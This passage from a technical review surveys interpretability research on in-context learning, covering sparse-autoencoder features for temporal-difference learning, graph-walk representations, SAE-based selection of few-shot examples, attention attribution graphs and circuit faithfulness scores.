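The choice of layer may also have made the effects look more scattered. Kharlapenko and colleagues steered at layer 12 of an 18-layer model, leaving only about five layers, compared with 13 in Gemma 2 2B. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could have a consistent effect near layer 12 that becomes diffuse by the time it reaches the logits. They propose repeating the test at successive layers to find where that happens.

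## Do sparse features show learning from the examples, or only recognition of known tasks?

Kharlapenko and colleagues' SAE learned its antonym feature from ordinary web text, so when the feature becomes active in a few-shot prompt, the model has probably recognised a task it already knew. Such recognition can't explain how a model learns something new from the prompt, such as an arbitrary word-label rule or the fact that going left is worth six points in a particular game. To explain that kind of learning, researchers need features that change as evidence builds up in the prompt, and some reason to think the model relies on them.

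Good performance on familiar tasks can't show whether a model is learning from the examples or recognizing a known task, because either ability can produce it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the training data came from a small set of chains, the network learned to identify which chain produced a sequence and recall that chain's transition probabilities. With enough different chains, it learned to count the transitions in the sequence, which also works on new chains.

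The counting strategy used induction heads, while the identification strategy used a different circuit that built a summary of the chain, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. Both strategies predict well on a familiar chain, so only an unfamiliar chain can reveal which one the network uses. Gibson and colleagues also showed that the task-vector circuit can do the counting in some architectures, so finding a task vector does not prove that the network is only recognizing a familiar chain.

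### Learning from rewards

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three tasks that it had to learn from the prompt. The first was a small game in which the model chooses left or right twice per episode. The first choice leads to an apple or an orange and earns no points, and the second earns points. The prompt records every earlier episode in lines like "You see an orange. You pick left. You get 6 points." Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, with random moves in the first seven. The model scored well above chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored at about chance.

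The difficulty is that the first choice matters only because of the points that come later. Temporal-difference learning, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, deals with this by keeping an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it computes an error and adjusts the estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

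Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much future reward counts, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Demircan and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ for this game.

Suppose the estimate for going right at the start is 2, and the best estimate from the orange state is 6. The agent goes right and gets no points. The error is $0 + 0.99 \times 6 - 2 = 3.94$, so the estimate rises to $2 + 0.1 \times 3.94 = 2.394$. After the same step, an agent that cares only about immediate reward ($\gamma = 0$) has an error of −2 and lowers its estimate to 1.8.

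The researchers fitted both kinds of agent to Llama's choices. The forward-looking agent fitted better, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). A third model, which repeated frequent past actions, did worse than chance.

To look for the error inside Llama, they trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each of its 80 layers. The training activations included versions of the game in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through, because these changes produce large errors. They then compared each feature's activation with the error the fitted agent computed. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the computed error and jumped at the same surprising moments.

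A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variance, and it is probably inflated because it was the best match from 80 dictionaries. The researchers also trained each SAE on a single task, so the study doesn't show whether a dictionary trained on general text would contain an error feature.

Still, this feature would differ in kind from one for antonyms. Its direction is fixed, but its activation depends on rewards that appear only in the prompt. A fixed dictionary could therefore describe part of a learning process without containing a feature for what is learned.

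### What changed when they removed the error features

Before each choice, Demircan and colleagues replaced the layer-34 activation with the SAE's reconstruction, with the error feature set to zero. The model scored significantly worse, and its choices looked less like those of the forward-looking agent. Zeroing the layer's least correlated feature instead did not reduce this resemblance. Since both edits used the reconstruction, poor reconstruction alone can't explain the difference. But the least correlated feature may have had little effect on the model at all, so Hoang and colleagues' random sets, matched for activity, were a stronger control.

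In another test, they clamped the error feature at −10. SAE features then matched the agent's value estimates and errors substantially less well. This suggests that later value estimates depend on the error feature, although the edit is extreme, since a ReLU never outputs negative values.

The second task used records of 50 agents learning to cross a 5-by-5 grid, with −1 point for each ordinary step and +1 for reaching the goal. Llama had to predict each agent's next move. It predicted the same sequence of moves better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones, so it was using the rewards as well as the pattern of moves. The researchers then zeroed four features, each from a different layer and each correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agent's error. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while zeroing the least correlated features in those layers made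 very little difference.

This is stronger evidence than a single feature in a single game, but it concerns a different skill, because the model was predicting how another agent learned.

### Familiar words in new relations

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk of 401 words on a graph with 15 nodes in three clusters, each node bearing an arbitrary word, and had to predict the next word. Temporal-difference learning can also learn a graph, by estimating how often each node will be visited in future. The resulting table is the successor representation, and for a transition matrix $P$ it is

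$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \cdots$$

Features in Llama correlated with this table at up to 0.62, compared with 0.49 for a plain table of transition probabilities. Features also correlated with the corresponding error signal at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simple measure of surprise. Zeroing the best-matching error feature in layer 64 lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy is 25%, because each word has four equally likely successors.

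Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, used a very similar task to study how a prompt can change what familiar words mean to a model. They placed words such as "apple", "bird" and "milk" at random on a 4-by-4 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long walk between neighbouring squares. They then averaged the residual stream for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. To measure this, they computed

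$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.

The structure in a prompt sometimes conflicts with one the model learned in training. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The two directions of greatest variation in the model's activations still showed the ordinary week, while the third and fourth showed the scrambled ring. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled ring when it predicted the next day.

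This is awkward for a sparse autoencoder because it learns its feature directions from ordinary text and then keeps them fixed. It may have a feature for "apple" but is very unlikely to have one for "next to 'bird' in this prompt". The new relation must appear as a combination of ordinary features or be left in the reconstruction error. In the weekday case, an SAE might well capture the features for the ordinary week and miss the weaker structure that determines the answer.

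### Testing SAEs on the graph task

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, tested this directly in Gemma 2 2B. They argue that the usual training objective treats the features at each token as independent of those at earlier tokens, even though a context of 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Their alternative splits each activation into two parts:

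$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

A small attention layer computes the predictable part, $z_{p,t}$, from the preceding tokens. The novel part, $z_{n,t}$, covers what remains and is sparse, like an ordinary SAE code. The method reconstructs activations about as well as standard SAEs.

On 500-word walks over a small graph, plots of the codes from three standard types of SAE showed the graph only partly, while plots of the predictable part showed it clearly. Lubana and colleagues then edited the final activation to resemble that of another node. When they used the predictable part, the edit changed the next-word predictions as the graph implied for 4 of the 9 nodes. None of the other codes allowed such an edit.

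Four out of nine is a modest success rate. The predictable part also has an advantage in this task because it is a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens. In a random walk, nearby earlier words are often neighbours on the graph, so averaging them could produce a representation of the graph even if the model did not use one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the same weakness differently, proposing to give each feature its own timescale without a division into two parts.

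The averaging problem may also apply to Park and colleagues' result. A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that a model can do the task by remembering which words followed which. Removing 32 random attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy only from about 0.90 to 0.85. Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered it to about 0.40, but the plot still looked like a grid. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid.

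Previous-token heads are the earlier heads in the induction circuit, and in a walk the word they copy forward is always a neighbour. The reply tested whether this is enough by starting with 16 random vectors and adding to each one the average of its neighbours:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

One round of this produced a clear grid. The toy model leaves out most of what a real network does and doesn't explain why the grid takes so many words to appear. But it suggests how the grid could be a by-product of computing the answer.

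If so, a standard SAE may be describing these activations reasonably well. At one position, its features could represent "apple" and "the previous word was 'bird'", and the grid would appear only when a researcher averaged many positions. The incomplete plots from standard SAEs would then be weak evidence that they fail to capture something the model uses.

The same argument weakens part of Demircan and colleagues' graph result. Adding the neighbours' average is the same as multiplying by $I + P$. The successor representation begins with $I + \gamma P$, so features could resemble it without any temporal-difference learning. The much better match for the error signal is harder to explain this way.

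Copying may not be the whole mechanism either. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two graphs in one prompt and found that the model represented both graphs at once, in separate directions. Adding the difference between the two representations moved the predictions towards the intended graph, while control vectors of the same length did not. They conclude that the model infers structure and copies at the same time. Patching late layers also transferred the preference for one graph almost completely, but activations in those layers may already contain the prediction, whichever mechanism produced it.

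A model can also represent a structure without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models (4 to 27 billion parameters) a random walk through a grid of words, then few-shot examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it. Although plots of the activations showed the grid, accuracy reached only about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid and was often lower in other settings. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The grid was also less clear in the same words' activations within the few-shot examples. A feature that reveals a new relation during the walk is therefore poor evidence that the model will apply that relation in a task.

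### Finding out which examples help

Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *PULSE* that some sets of examples help a model much more than others. They look for SAE features that differ between the better and worse sets, and use these features to choose examples. They work with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly on classifying news topics, opinions in restaurant and laptop reviews, and emotions in dialogue.

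Their method compares different sets of examples for the same query, so that a hard query doesn't distort the result.

1. Take 64 labelled queries from the training data and draw 32 random sets of examples for each.
2. Measure how much each set helps. In classification, this is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the strongest wrong label, compared with the same quantity when the prompt has no examples.
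3. Run each prompt through the model and the SAE, and average each feature's activation over all the tokens in the prompt.
4. For every pair of sets for the same query, record the difference in helpfulness, $\Delta U$, and the difference in each feature's average activation, $\Delta A_j$.
5. Score each feature by how well the two differences agree.

The score is

$$S_j = \frac{\sum \Delta U\,\Delta A_j}{n\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta A_j) + \varepsilon}}$$

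where $n$ is the number of pairs (31,744 here) and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To invent a case, suppose one set raises the margin by 1.2 and another by 0.4, and a feature averages 0.5 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The pair adds $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ to the sum. A feature that was more active with the worse set would get a negative contribution.

For Gemma, Hao and colleagues kept the 512 highest and 512 lowest scores and set the rest to zero. They then ranked new sets of examples by the change in feature activations each set caused, weighted by these scores. They tested the ranking on four datasets with 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples in both models, and it was best or tied for best in 30 of the 32 comparisons. Some of these wins were by a single query, so the averages are more informative. On average, accuracy was 3.89 percentage points higher in Gemma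 and 3.58 higher in Llama with the ranking than with examples chosen because their SAE features resembled the query's.

Ranking every possible set of examples from a large pool is impractical, so they also built a retriever that scores examples one at a time. When comparing an example with the query, it gives more weight to features with larger scores, regardless of sign. It then combines the result with plain SAE similarity. The retriever was the most accurate method in 25 of the 32 comparisons and beat plain similarity by an average of 2.93 points in Gemma and 1.99 in Llama.

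It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the particular features. With four examples in Gemma, the weighted measure alone reached 73.5%, only 1.3 points more than a version with randomly chosen features. Plain similarity reached 74.7% and the blend 77.3%. The published controls do not include a blend of plain similarity with random features, which would show whether the selected features matter. Changing the random seed can also shift Gemma's accuracy on a dataset by several points.

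Plain similarity uses no labelled queries, so Hao and colleagues also compared their retriever, PULSE, with one trained on feedback from the model. With four examples, the two were nearly equal on classification, both scoring 77.3% in Gemma, and 80.8% and 80.2% in Llama. PULSE used 32 sets of examples for each of 64 queries, and the trained retriever used 16 single examples for each of 128 queries, so both required 2,048 scored prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PULSE got 54.7% right, the trained retriever 44.5%, and random examples 49.2%. The trained retriever was a poor standard of comparison on GSM8K because it did worse than random examples.

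The scores also transfer between datasets. Using scores from one dataset to retrieve examples for another gave an average accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 77.3% when each dataset used its own scores. Combining the features from the other three datasets gave 76.7%, 1.8 points above the best alternative method.

Most pairs of datasets had few selected features in common. Of the features selected for exactly two datasets, 44% had a positive score on one and a negative score on the other, close to the 50% expected from random signs. The retriever can still transfer because it discards the signs and relies partly on plain similarity, so its transfer doesn't show that the datasets share features for "a helpful example".

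### Prediction, intervention and the missing algorithm

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), treats predicting an outcome, controlling a task and identifying the model's own mechanism as separate claims that need separate tests. PULSE provides good evidence for prediction, and its retriever puts that prediction to practical use. Hao and colleagues describe their feature analysis as associational and leave interventions to future work. A feature could be more active in helpful prompts merely because the helpful examples share a topic. For instance, the top feature for restaurant reviews responds to phrases such as "desserts; got favorable reviews", which describe the examples' content.

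PULSE also can't distinguish learning from recognition. News topics and sentiment almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, so a helpful set of examples may only make the labels and format clearer. Because PULSE averages activations over the whole prompt, a feature that grew steadily from the first example to the fourth would look the same as one that was moderately active throughout. Repeating the method on arbitrary word-label rules, with activations recorded after each example, would be a better test of learning.

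Demircan and colleagues intervened on certain features, so they have evidence that those features affect behaviour. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a controlled edit shows what the edit does, and explaining the unedited computation requires more evidence. To carry out temporal-difference learning, Llama would have to estimate the values of the old and new states, subtract, and apply the correction the next time it faces the same choice. Demircan and colleagues found features that resemble the errors and the values, but did not trace the subtraction or the correction. A feature that only meant "that went better than expected" would also correlate with the error, and removing it could also lead to worse choices.

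One could separate these possibilities by raising the error feature by a known amount after a single episode. If the model follows the update rule, its later estimate for the action just taken should rise by $\alpha$ times the change in the error, and its estimates for unrelated actions should not change. The correction would have to reach the later choice through attention, and Demircan and colleagues leave open which heads would carry it and whether induction heads could.

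## How much do attribution graphs show when the work is done by attention?

In a few-shot prompt, an example can affect the answer only if attention carries information from it to the final arrow. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", some heads have to attend to "cold" and "small", and picking out those positions is a large part of the task. An attribution graph freezes the attention patterns, so an edge from a feature on "cold" to one at the final arrow doesn't show why a head attended to "cold" rather than "hot".

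The edge also doesn't show which heads were responsible, since it adds up the contributions of every head, and every chain of heads, between the two features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe both gaps and a way to fill them. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt has a strong direct edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally".

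Kamath and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, say this missing information makes the graphs useless for many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues had already estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though frozen attention is not the only reason.

### Which of Anthropic's prompts were few-shot?

Very few of them were. The table lists the prompts closest to in-context tasks, including two from the work of Ameisen and colleagues.

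| Prompt | Worked examples | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 1 | Training |
| "grass: green sky: blue corn: yellow carrot: orange strawberry:" | 4 | Training |
| The "Aunt Sally" sentence | 0 | The prompt |
| 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' (French for 'The opposite of "small" is "') | 0 | Training |
| A multiple-choice question about the end of World War II | 0 | Training, to choose an option in the prompt |
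| A yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana | 0 | Training |

Only the first two have worked examples. Ameisen and colleagues used the first to compare two kinds of transcoder and the second while developing their method, so neither use was a study of how a model infers a task from examples.

The French prompt is the closest to the running example, but it names the task. Its original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large". The researchers suspected that certain attention heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but couldn't confirm this or explain what would make such heads act on this prompt.

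### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

A head uses separate weights to decide where to attend and what to copy. For the first decision, it turns the residual stream at the current position into a query and the stream at each available position into a key. The score for a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is

$$s_{qk} = \frac{(W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

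where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}$$

The score is linear in $x_q$ if $x_k$ stays fixed, and the other way round. Kamath and colleagues use this to bring in the features. They replace each position's vector with its SAE features, plus the usual constant and error. Multiplying out gives

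$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\,w_{ij} + r, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $r$ collects every term that involves a constant or an error. The terms add up exactly to the score, so a researcher can sort them by size and read off the feature pairs that mattered most. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a similar expansion and points out that $w_{ij}$ depends only on the weights. If two features strongly attract each other in one head, they do so in every prompt where both are active, apart from some approximation in handling normalisation.

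This invented example has two features on each side. At the final arrow, "an answer comes next" has an activation of 2 and "English text" has 1. At "cold", "completes a pair of opposites" has an activation of 3 and "adjective" has 2.

| Feature at the final arrow | Feature at "cold" | Activations | $w_{ij}$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer comes next | Completes a pair of opposites | 2 × 3 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
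| An answer comes next | Adjective | 2 × 2 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| English text | Completes a pair of opposites | 1 × 3 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| English text | Adjective | 1 × 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

If we leave out $r$, the score for "cold" is 3.5. At "hot", only the adjective feature is active, so the score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. If these were the only two positions, the head would give "cold" 97% of its attention. Without the opposites feature, both scores would be −0.1 and "cold" would get 50%. Kharlapenko and colleagues held attention fixed when they removed detection features, so their test would have missed an effect like this.

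If "small" is added with the same score as "cold", the share of attention on "cold" drops from 97% to 49%, although none of its own four terms has changed. Kamath and colleagues list this among their method's limits, because the method explains scores but the attention pattern depends on how the scores compare. They can inspect the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the positions and features that reduced attention.

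Many models use rotary position embeddings, which create another difficulty because they change the query and key calculation according to each token's position. Part of the attention score then comes from position rather than from any feature in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues believe the method extends to such models, but they leave the effects of position out of their induction example.

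### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if that head contributed to the answer. If two features are five layers apart, then in each layer information can pass through one head or skip attention. With 16 heads per layer, there are $17^5$, or about 1.4 million, possible routes.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in a row. The part of an edge that attention carries, from source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ to target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, is

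$$\sum_h a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\big)\,\alpha_h(p_t, p_s)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations, $O_h V_h$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to whatever it copies, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight. Each term is that head's loading on the edge. A researcher finds the heads with large loadings and then lists the feature pairs behind their attention scores.

This loses one of the main advantages of transcoders, because edges through an MLP are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues accepted this loss because, in their two alternatives, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

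### Induction by meaning

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found the two stages that Olsson and colleagues had described. First, a group of heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Their scores came mainly from first-name features at "Sally" pairing with features at "Aunt" for a title that precedes a name. Then other heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". These heads appeared to combine a general preference for names with a more specific preference for names of aunts and uncles.

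So these heads did not rely only on matching the preceding token, which is all an induction head can use in a sequence of random tokens. To test the second rule, the researchers picked the heads with high loadings, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads. They then changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the first "Sally", but only in those heads' attention scores, so what the heads would copy stayed the same. With the features removed, the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

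This is much better evidence than a frozen graph, because it changes only which position the heads attend to. The researchers suspect they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending to a position. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

A second version of the prompt had "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and ended in "Aunt Mary". "Mary" features paired with features for the token after "Mary", and "name of aunt or uncle" features paired with each other. Cross pairings, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. A head can therefore match on both an exact word and a meaning at once. A similar combination would be useful in few-shot prompts, where the arrow repeats exactly but the words around it share only a relation.

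### Antonyms and multiple choice

In the French antonym prompt, a limited group of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side of these heads made the model much less likely to answer with the French for "large", and it began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The heads therefore act on this prompt partly because an "opposite" feature is active at the position where the model predicts the answer.

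In the French prompt, the word "contraire" can activate that feature. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", no word names the task, so any such feature would have to get its information from the examples. An obvious candidate is the antonym execution feature that Kharlapenko and colleagues found at the arrows, but they found it in a different model, Gemma 1 2B, and did not test whether it influences where any head attends.

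In the multiple-choice case, Haiku was asked when World War II ended and had to select from three options in the prompt, 1776, 1945 and 1865. It answered "B". The original graph had an edge from the letter "B" in the list of options to the output "B", so it had the same problem as the "Sally" graph. In the new analysis, the researchers found a fairly small set of heads that attend to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. These heads seem to do this to some degree whatever the query, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, they suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, and they report that the results supported this account.

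The researchers could not work out how the model decides that 1945 is correct. The features on "1945" received input from features for the end of World War II, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

### When attending is the computation

In the banana case, attention does more than move a result the model has already computed. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls "yellow" and compares it with the colour in the question, as one might expect.

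Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for statements that don't fit together. Both received strong input from features on "banana", many of them generic noun features. These inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the two answers. The clear difference was in which heads carried the information. The researchers call the two groups concordance heads and discordance heads. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and pairing "banana" with "red" does the reverse. The comparison happens in the attention score, so a graph with frozen attention doesn't explain it.

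Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse an answer. Switching from "No" to "Yes" took larger changes to the concordance heads than switching from "Yes" to "No" took in the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a claim, while one discordance head is enough to signal that something is wrong.

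The same heads also help the model check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23, and "No" when the 5 is changed to a 6. At "23", features for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which are also useful for continuing number sequences, pair with the feature for "5" or "6" on the second number. The model seems to recognise a sequence that goes up in fives, with no clear sign that it computes the sum first.

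Similar heads could help explain how task-detection features form if they compare an example's output with its input. Mismatched pairs ruined performance on most of Bakalova and colleagues' tasks, so the model they studied must be sensitive to whether the input and output match. A head that responds to "cold" and "hot" as opposites could supply this information at "cold". Nobody appears to have tested this, and Kamath and colleagues list in-context learning among the subjects they want to study next.

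Their examples come from one model whose weights are not public. They also label each head by what it does on the prompt in question and don't expect that to be its only role, so a "concordance head" may do something quite different in a few-shot prompt.

### Replacing attention with simpler units

A single attention head can contribute to many behaviours, each of which can also involve many other heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues present preliminary evidence that behaviours are spread across heads. They trained features that move information between positions using a learned combination of a layer's heads. Restricting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and made the results harder to interpret.

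They also considered the simpler option of training SAEs on the attention output, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did. This can't show why a head attended where it did, and a researcher could often have guessed the features from an ordinary attribution graph. In a more ambitious attempt, they trained a wide attention layer made of many simple heads to imitate the original layer. Some of the heads were readable, but the group could not overcome problems in training the layer.

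He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, use a similar idea, which they call low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. They replace an attention layer with a large number of very simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. An ordinary head can copy many kinds of information at once, while a Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction. If $r_h$ is the direction it reads and $u_h$ the direction it writes, its output at position $q$ is

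$$z_h(q)\,u_h, \qquad z_h(q) = \sum_{k \le q} \alpha_h(q,k)\,(r_h \cdot x_k)$$

The number $z_h(q)$ works like a feature activation, except that it splits into contributions from earlier positions. For example, a researcher could see directly that a Lorsa head active at the final arrow gets most of its activation from "cold" and "small".

He and colleagues tested Lorsa on Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B and found cleaner, more specific versions of known types of head, including induction heads. They also replaced the attention in a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and the MLPs with transcoders. The resulting graph showed the induction circuit, with the attention scores traced to pairs of features. They found no behaviours more interesting than this, which they attributed to the small model's limited abilities.

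Their group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since applied the combination to Qwen3-1.7B and calls the result a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in April 2026 that users could generate its graphs on Neuronpedia (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The graphs show Lorsa heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Clicking a triangle lists the features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. The released set is labelled "16k-k64", which suggests about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active at each token.

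Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* gives no figures for how closely the complete replacement model matches Qwen, and neither does the announcement. This omission is serious because a poor match in attention adds to the transcoders' errors. Kamath and colleagues rejected similar designs for this reason. They instead split the attention scores of the model's own heads, so their terms describe attention that occurred in the model. The Neuronpedia graphs explain the attention of Lorsa heads, which could match the original layer's output while attending to different positions.

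### Making the model's own attention sparser

Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to interpret. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every attention link. They continue training the model to use as few open links as possible while keeping its prediction loss near a target. A closed gate blocks its link completely, whereas ordinary attention always lets a little information through.

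| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7B) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. GPT-2, trained on sequences of 64 tokens, has far less than one open link per token in each head, so most tokens in most heads attend to nothing. When the sparse GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, far fewer heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter, and the remaining heads had the pattern typical of induction heads.

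This also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. Draye and colleagues report that the sparse GPT-2's graphs needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs. They also traced a prompt about the opposite of "large" through its queries and keys. That prompt, like the French one, names the task instead of showing examples.

The result applies to the retrained model, which may do the task differently from the original. Average loss is also a weak check for few-shot prompting, because most of the text used to compute it contains no few-shot prompts. A model could therefore lose some of its ability to learn from examples while its loss barely changed.

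### Few-shot graphs on open models

No one seems to have done a systematic attribution-graph study of few-shot prompts on an open model. Kharlapenko and colleagues' antonym circuit comes from few-shot prompts, but it is a sparse feature circuit averaged over many of them. It doesn't show which features led a head to attend to "cold" in any one prompt.

Published graph studies of open models have mostly examined topics other than few-shot prompting. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines planning in Qwen 3 models, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) looks at how models handle different languages, and Goodfire has studied how GPT-2 judges which number is greater. Lin and colleagues used the familiar prompt about Dallas and Austin as their example for the complete replacement model. Some of the thousands of graphs that users have made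 on Neuronpedia may well be of few-shot prompts, but a graph doesn't count as a finding until someone has labelled or tested it.

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that computing a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen 3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Memory is a tighter limit, so the study traced only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph. A prompt with 16 short examples has about 64 tokens, which would leave roughly 117 features per token across all layers.

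Attention has been the bigger difficulty. When Lindsey and colleagues wrote their joint review with four other organisations, nobody had yet reproduced the extension to attention on open models. They listed as an open question whether in-context learning builds new circuits from the prompt or draws on existing ones. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes circuit tracing as keeping the original attention patterns fixed.

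Researchers may not need SAEs to fill this gap. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds, without training a dictionary, the features that an attention head matches. Labelling the graphs is also becoming less laborious. However, the automatic method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which was tried on prompts about capitals, ignores each feature's layer and token position when grouping features. In a few-shot prompt, it could group an antonym feature on "cold" with one at the final arrow, and the graph would lose the step in which attention connects them.

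## How much of the behaviour do these circuits reproduce, and what is left in the error?

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.6 with about 500 nodes, the only circuit score here that comes from few-shot prompts. It is hard to judge whether 0.6 is good, because the other available scores measure rather different things.

The table below lists the main ones. One row comes from an informal attempt to repeat Marks and colleagues' agreement experiment in Gemma 2 2B with Google's open dictionaries.

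| Source | Model | Task | Few-shot? | Left intact | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Gemma 1 2B | Simple tasks, averaged | Yes | Probably the first 10 of 18 layers; error nodes unclear | About 500 nodes | 0.6 faithfulness |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Agreement, four sentence types | No | First 2 of 6 layers; some error nodes | Under 100 nodes | Over 0.5 faithfulness |
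| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Agreement across a clause | No | As above | 86 nodes | 0.21 faithfulness |
| Informal repeat | Gemma 2 2B | Agreement across a clause | No | Some error nodes | About 1,000 nodes | 0.83 faithfulness, or 0.53 on confident prompts |
| *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* | Gemma 9B | Best of several circuits | No | All computation between four SAEs; no error nodes | Under 20 features | 0.95 faithfulness |
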